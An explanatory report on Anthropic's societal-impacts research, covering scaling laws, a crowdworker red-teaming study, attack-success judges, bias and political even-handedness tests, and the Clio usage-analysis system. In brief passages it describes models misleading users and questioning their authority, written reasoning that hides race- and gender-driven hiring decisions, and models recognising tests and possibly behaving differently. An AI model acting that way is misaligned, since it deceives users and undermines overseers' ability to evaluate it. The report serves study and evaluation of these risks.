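# Evaluating the societal impacts of AI: Anthropic's research on harms, bias, misuse and unexpected abilities

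## The research direction and its starting argument: predictable progress, unpredictable abilities

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that builds the Claude family of language models. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Anthropic also studies how these models affect society: how people use them, what harm they can cause, whether they treat some groups worse than others, and how they affect work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) lists this research, under the title "Societal impacts and evaluations", as the last of six directions of safety research.

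The two-paragraph passage describes an approach based on tools and measurements for evaluating the capabilities, limitations and social impact of AI systems, and it cites three studies. One analysed why large models are predictable in general but surprising in detail. Another used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. The most recent found that models can follow instructions to reduce bias and stereotyping. Anthropic's stated aims were to evaluate and mitigate harmful behaviour, predict how people might use the systems, study their economic impact, and inform policy inside and outside the company. The interest in economic impact later led to the Anthropic Economic Index.

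These aims call for different kinds of measurement. A capability test can show whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but a capable model may well refuse when a stranger asks for one, so its tendencies need a separate test. No test of the model alone can show whether anyone then loses money, because that also depends on spam filters, banks and the recipient's wariness. Drawing conclusions about the world from a test requires both construct validity, which means the test measures what its makers say it measures, and external validity, which means its results hold in ordinary use.

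### Loss and scaling laws

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" presents the argument for the whole research direction, which uses a few technical terms. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

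Loss is the average size of that error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

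A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. In the notation most researchers use, the common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. E is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the constants, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

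After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, which the formula above does not cover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to give responses that a separate model of human preferences scores highly. Other kinds reward the model for solving problems, for instance by writing code that works.

### The four claims of 2022

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues made four claims about large models. They acknowledged that other researchers had already made most of these points, and presented the combination as their contribution.

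Ganguli and colleagues began with smooth general scaling. Loss falls predictably when developers increase parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions, and lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks. This makes large models attractive to investors, because a company can estimate what a given improvement will cost. Harmful properties can scale smoothly too. In their tests, larger models produced steadily more toxic text, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language.

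The second claim was that specific abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version did so 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, scored under 30% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge at every size below 6 billion parameters, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. At 280 billion parameters, it scored 60%. A family of Google models that write computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% correct when the size next doubled. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than any single day. They wrote that abrupt jumps affect only a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare".

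The third claim was about open-ended inputs. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right prompts.

To show how such a hidden ability could do harm, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict if a criminal defendant would reoffend, a task they believe no language model should perform. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The records include risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that the news organisation ProPublica had found to be inaccurate and racially biased. The researchers gave models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants, with a few worked examples, and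 asked for a prediction. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and was not built for this task, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

Bias rose along with accuracy. The measure of bias was the false positive rate: among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the system had marked as likely to. For COMPAS, this rate was 1.92 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, it was 1.5 times as high when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 times as high when race was included.

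The language model had lower false positive rates than COMPAS for both groups (30% against 45% for Black defendants), although the gap between the groups was wider in relative terms. Since its overall accuracy was also slightly lower, it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend. Ganguli and colleagues warned that datasets like this one contain many measurement errors and biases, and can be a poor basis for claims about real courts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to real defendants. It better supports a narrower claim, that a general text predictor had picked up a contentious skill, with a racial skew, and that its developers learned of it only because they tested for it.

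The fourth point is that outputs are open-ended, so the answer is hard to foresee even when the question is fixed. When the researchers asked an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems and got details wrong. When asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading replies and questioned the authority of the person asking.

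Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable returns encourage companies to build and release ever larger models, even though nobody can list in advance what those models will be able to do. They proposed publicly subsidised computing power for academics, more red teaming and shared knowledge of how to do it, better evaluation tools (including tools that search for unknown abilities), experiments with company oversight and regulation, and a systematic study of the jumps in ability. Much of Anthropic's later work on societal impacts follows the proposals that a company can carry out alone.

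### Are the jumps real?

Researchers came to call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such abilities often appear without warning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed the idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how the tests are scored. Arithmetic tests, for example, usually give no credit unless the whole answer is right.

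If an answer needs five correct tokens and the model's errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the fifth power. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an answer of fifty tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Five-token answer fully correct | Fifty-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
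| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In the middle column alone, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but the left column shows that the model was already getting half the tokens right.

This could explain part of GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-3 does not split numbers so neatly and some sums have four digits. The per-digit scores rise much more gradually, though the last increase is still large. But GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so even a gradual improvement over that thirteenfold gap would look sudden.

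A good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a dangerous recipe with one wrong step may be useless. If harm depends on the complete answer, the jump in harm is real even when the underlying skill grew slowly. The fifty-token column suggests that long tasks make this worse, because success stays near zero until accuracy per token is very high. The argument about scoring still offers a way to predict these jumps, by measuring the finer score, extrapolating it, and working out when whole answers will become reliable.

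That has proved possible for some tasks and not for others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2025 analysis led by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. Multiple-choice tests pose a separate problem because the score depends on both how much probability the model gives the right option and how it spreads the rest over the wrong ones.

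Forecasters have predicted abilities more successfully from a model's loss than from its size. Lourie and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. That condition is hard to meet because developers keep changing the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small-scale experiments. Better data made training 12 times more efficient in its use of computing power, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2025 finding is also little help in predicting what models could do at a loss that no one has yet reached.

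All of these methods also need a test for the ability in question, so they don't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. The dispute therefore does not weaken the claim about open-ended inputs.

### Is the progress smooth?

The smooth curves of 2022 are harder to produce than they might look, because they describe well-tuned training. Lourie and colleagues trained small models under many settings, such as the size of each adjustment during training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. One emerged with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Small errors also compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

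Until recently, outsiders could not check the curve for the largest commercial models because companies kept their losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared yardstick. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of roughly 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

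In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR then fitted two straight lines to the figures. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code.

This acceleration is compatible with smooth progress, because a scaling law relates loss to resources, while METR's chart plots progress against dates. If a company's computing power grew at a steady percentage each year and nothing else changed, the formula would predict smaller and smaller yearly gains. An acceleration therefore means that the company spent more, found better data or methods, or both. The published chart does not show which of these happened, and Raschka wished for a version with training computation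 on the horizontal axis.

The forum user gw offered a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. The rest of the data make this plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Since GPT-4 had already improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, METR's slow early line is largely an average of one early drop and a long plateau. The measurement is also uncertain, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, which can shift the loss. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that the bend was an artefact, but did not rule it out.

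This narrows the 2022 claim but doesn't refute it. Loss is predictable for a given training recipe and a known budget. How it changes from year to year depends on when companies spend money and when their researchers have good ideas, and a policymaker who wants to know what next year's models will be like needs to predict that change.

Loss is still as weak a predictor of particular abilities as Ganguli and colleagues said. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a forecast more about how important those capabilities will be than what they will be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

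Pachocki suggested that companies agree on levels of loss that they would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but considered it inadequate as the basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Pachocki had already conceded much of this. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), his own post names four problems, including advances outside pretraining.

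Pretraining loss does not capture large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, looks for the same effect in reasoning models with public weights. Among models of equal loss, scores on a general capabilities index still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a developer could hold its loss constant and still release a noticeably more capable system each year, and it would have to test the finished system to find out what had been added.

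## Controlled tests of models: red teaming and bias experiments

Researchers can test what a finished model will do by putting it in situations they design. Anthropic's work on societal impacts has relied on two kinds of controlled test, red teaming and bias experiments. In a bias experiment, researchers ask the same question many times and change one detail, such as a person's race. Because researchers choose the inputs, they can usually tell what caused a difference in the outputs, but it is harder to establish whether the result holds outside the test.

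### The 2022 red-teaming study

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 US crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models and collected 38,961 attempts. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, on a topic the worker chose. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

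The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a filtered model, which wrote 16 drafts of each reply and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
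- an RLHF model, trained with the same scoring model

The scoring model was trained on workers' choices between pairs of replies. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which type they faced, so the best attackers could not concentrate on the weakest models.

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types stayed about the same. The filtered models resisted best overall, often by being evasive, which makes a model safe but less useful. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same sample conversations had reduced toxic text in their earlier tests. They suggested that the fixed prompts in those tests were less adversarial than a person who can adapt.

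The result for RLHF appears in only one of the study's two main measures, which weakens it. The scoring model's grade for the worst reply in each conversation improved with model size, but the workers' ratings of their success showed no clear trend. Some improvement in the grades was to be expected, because RLHF had trained the models to earn high grades from the scoring model. The larger models may have become better at earning high grades without becoming equally better at resisting people's attacks.

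About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by repeatedly asking for insulting terms with small changes to the request. When Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for very prolific and skilled workers, the main results held.

A larger gap is that the workers never tried some kinds of attack. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet nobody asked for a malicious program, and Anthropic's staff knew of successful attacks that don't appear in the data. Red teaming is meant to deal with the problem of open-ended inputs, but it has the same problem, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. It can therefore prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is poor evidence that a model is safe.

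### What counts as a successful attack

People often disagree about whether an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the attacker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

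Many researchers now leave this decision to software and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the chosen judge counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 used such a rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

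Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated judges on identical outputs from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older open models made by Meta. One of the researchers also labelled half of the outputs by hand, 520 from each model. On this half, the success rates the judges reported for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed on which model was weaker.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
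|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. In one example, a model asked to write fake news produced a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a person might see no possible harm in it. Other disagreements come from mistakes. OpenAI Moderation reads the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

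Even the human labels do not show which model is weaker, because of sampling error: a different set of prompts would have given slightly different rates. For two independent samples, the standard error of the gap between the rates is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of responses. With rates of 0.042 and 0.050 and 520 responses each, the standard error is about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The gap itself is 0.8 points, which amounts to four responses. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true gap could be anything from roughly 2 points in Llama 3's favour to 3 points in Llama 2's. To separate the models on a gap this small, researchers would need more than 5,000 responses from each.

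The 4.2-point gap measured with OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant by the researchers' test, even though it came largely from flagging refusals. Collecting more responses would have made this wrong result look more certain without correcting the error in how responses were judged.

The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. Large differences are still visible despite these limits. Of the two attack methods the study compared, the same one was more effective under every judge, by between 58 and 91 points. An attack success rate can therefore distinguish a model on which attacks nearly always succeed from one on which they rarely do, but it is a poor basis for ranking two models that both resist most attacks.

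### Bias in hypothetical decisions

Bias experiments avoid part of this difficulty because researchers compare answers to questions that differ only in the trait being tested, without having to decide whether any single answer is harmful. The 2022 experiment on reoffending lacked this control because it compared real groups of defendants who also differed in other ways.

When Anthropic announced this line of research, it cited *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of how instructions affect bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, report that models in that study discriminated against protected groups, for instance in admissions to a law school course, and that suitable instructions largely removed the effect. They extended the approach to many more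 kinds of decision, using a four-step method.

1. A language model proposed decisions that people might hand to an AI system, and wrote a question about each with blanks for age, race and gender. A "yes" always favoured the person in question. The researchers discarded unsuitable questions and kept 70, on matters such as loans, visas, organ transplants and refunds.
2. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups. This gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.
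3. They gave each prompt to Claude 2 and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes", which contains more information than the answer alone.
4. They converted each probability to log odds and compared every group with a baseline, a 60-year-old white man.

If p is the probability of "yes", the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The discrimination score of a group is then, in essence,

score = average log odds for the group − average log odds for the baseline

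Tamkin and colleagues estimated the score with a regression that accounts for differences between the 70 decisions, but they confirmed that simple subtraction gives very similar results. Zero means no discrimination, and a positive score means discrimination in the group's favour. If the baseline person has a 0.5 probability of a "yes", a score of 1.0 means that someone in the group has a probability of 0.73, and a score of 0.15 means a probability of 0.54.

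Log odds keep a bias visible when most answers are close to 0 or 1, but they can also make it look more consequential than it is. Two applicants with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 differ by about 1.1 in log odds, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would approve both.

Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline, and disfavoured older people. When only names indicated race and gender, the effects of race and non-binary gender shrank, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the bias but not its direction. For example, emotional wording increased it and a formal list of facts reduced it.

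The direction is the opposite of what the study of moral self-correction had found for protected groups. Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or training against racism and sexism may have generalized too far. The researchers declined to say how much positive discrimination a developer should remove, since people disagree about affirmative action, and offered their method as a way for others to adjust the amount.

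The researchers adjusted the level of discrimination by adding sentences to the prompt. Two of the most effective additions were a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to imagine the profile without the person's protected characteristics. Each cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15. A model could also score zero by giving everybody the same answer, so the researchers checked how much the decisions had changed in other ways. With these two additions, the new answers still correlated at about 0.92 with the old ones.

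### Realistic hiring prompts

Tamkin and colleagues used one-paragraph descriptions and warned that longer documents such as CVs might change their conclusions. Karvonen and Marks tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models whether to interview job applicants, using real CVs and changing only the signals of race and gender. Every prompt included instructions against bias. In the simple version of the test, these instructions reduced bias, as they had in Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 study.

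They then added details an employer might well include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for an open model from Mistral grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps in the main results reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. For comparison, the score of 0.15 that remained in the earlier study corresponds to a shift of about 4 points from an even chance.

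The effect was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description of itself, an obvious possible cause, and the gap stayed about the same.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either and gave only neutral-sounding grounds for each decision, so an employer who audited it would not have found the problem.

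Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. They took the average activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model encodes race. While the model ran, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they applied it only to open models. An employer who rents a commercial model could not use it without the developer's help.

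These experiments still only simulate hiring. Most of the prompts had no job description, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. But Karvonen and Marks reproduced the earlier success before finding conditions where the instructions failed. The instructions therefore most likely work in short, artificial prompts and become unreliable in the longer, more natural ones that employers use.

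### Political even-handedness and current bias results

A fair model should give the same answer whatever an applicant's race, but opposing political requests need different answers, so Anthropic tests whether its models treat the two sides equally well. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues, according to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026). The company released the political test in November 2025. The Trump administration was then stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*.

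*Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One prompt might ask for an argument that Democrats have the better health policy, and the other for the same argument about Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on whether the model treated the pair even-handedly, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. A model that wrote a long essay for one side and a single sentence for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

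The first results in the table come from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, and the later ones from *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 3–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3–5% |
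| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% | 43.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.5% | 47.0% | 13.5% |

In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

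The measures capture different things. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on even-handedness, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views far more often. A model can score well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. Even-handedness also differs from accuracy, because on some disputed questions the evidence favours one side.

The grader raises the same question as the red-teaming judges, with the added problem that Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. Anthropic checked the grades on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as a second grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

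The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran its own test with 36 pairs of prompts and a judge from outside Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, so 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. The test also had a different design from Anthropic's, so it does not measure the rate that Anthropic put at 99%.

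For social bias, Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. Its ambiguous questions invite a stereotype without giving any evidence for it. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is forgetful. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. *Section 8* reports a perfect score for Mythos Preview on these questions and a bias of 0.01%. This rules out crude stereotyping, but a test that a model passes perfectly cannot show further improvement. BBQ's short, artificial questions also resemble the prompts on which Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic listed three tests under "bias and integrity", none of which is a realistic hiring task: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity.

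Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model's results on bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, and its election integrity results were slightly lower, within the margin of error.

The election tests repeat a pattern from 2022, in which models look safer when tested with fixed prompts than in conversation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of a covert influence campaign, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

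### Models that recognise tests

All of these results apply to ordinary use only if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often distinguish a test from real use, even when it does not say so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more reliably and mention it less.

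If he is right, a fall in such mentions is not reassuring by itself. Anthropic measures how often a model says it is being tested, and Opus 4.6 did better on this measure than Opus 4.5. But the system card warns that the model's unspoken recognition of tests confounds the result.

The same doubt applies when a newer model behaves better in a test than an older one. Its training may have improved its conduct, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers can look for the second effect by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. But if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Opus 4.6 often could, the second group will also include runs in which it recognised the test.

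## Records of real use: misuse, dependence and economic activity

In ordinary conversations there is no test for a model to detect, and the conversations can reveal uses that no tester thought of. Anthropic holds millions of them, but they contain a lot of private information, and people could read only a small fraction of them.

### How Clio reads conversations

Anthropic's solution is to have Claude read the records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system that does this, which was also called Clio and is now called Anthropic Insights.

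1. The system draws a sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
3. The system turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then sorts the answers into clusters.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
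5. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test covered only topics, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the 2024 study did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's feelings.

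The system also tends to overstate harm. Its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable", to measure how common a behaviour is, and to use the clusters only to see what each category contains.

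Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations for privacy and found no private information in the final clusters. In 2026, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results. They identified none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. These checks are reassuring but offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by outside researchers, examines how to extract private information from summaries of this kind. Anthropic considered whether an attacker could plant conversations to push a target's conversations into a small, revealing cluster. It judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

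### Misuse

Clio can find misuse that does not show up in any single conversation. In 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Red teaming would probably have missed this, because a tester who asks for one bland web article sees nothing wrong with the reply.

Anthropic also publishes reports on the misuse it has investigated, most recently in September 2026. According to the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which summarises that report, state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company also saw new patterns of misuse in weapons development and surveillance. In response, it gathered its scattered rules on deception into one section, which took effect in November.

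Such reports establish that a kind of misuse happens. They give no rate, and they leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect.

### Two measures of election use

There are both usage records and an outside test for the 2026 US midterm elections. In October, Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% broke the company's election rules. That last figure is roughly 1 in 250 of the conversations about elections. In a sample of this size, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double.

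Interest then rose steeply, and on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding when the conversation was about judicial races and ballot measures. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data Anthropic had released, also found that users mostly sought information rather than recommendations.

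The outside test checked whether such information was right. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions from seven AI services. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the October results for NPR. About 14% of all answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

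Some of these errors could keep a person from voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Across all seven services, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter.

Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Anthropic's objection was reasonable, since a model that does not search the web has to rely on older training data. In an earlier test by Anthropic, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, though a search does not guarantee a correct answer. McQue reported that the nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of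 interface explains little of the error rate.

Both findings can be true because Anthropic counted users' requests that broke its rules, while the nonprofit counted Claude's mistakes in answering legitimate questions. A person who asks for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date has broken no rule, so the conversation falls among the harmless 0.51%. Multiplying the two figures would not give a valid estimate of how many voters Claude misled, because the testers chose their own questions and Anthropic did not publish how many users asked about deadlines or polling places.

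### Dependence and distorted judgment

A conversation can also harm a user without either side breaking a rule. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this risk disempowerment potential. They used Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. After filtering out purely technical exchanges, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest on a scale from none to severe.

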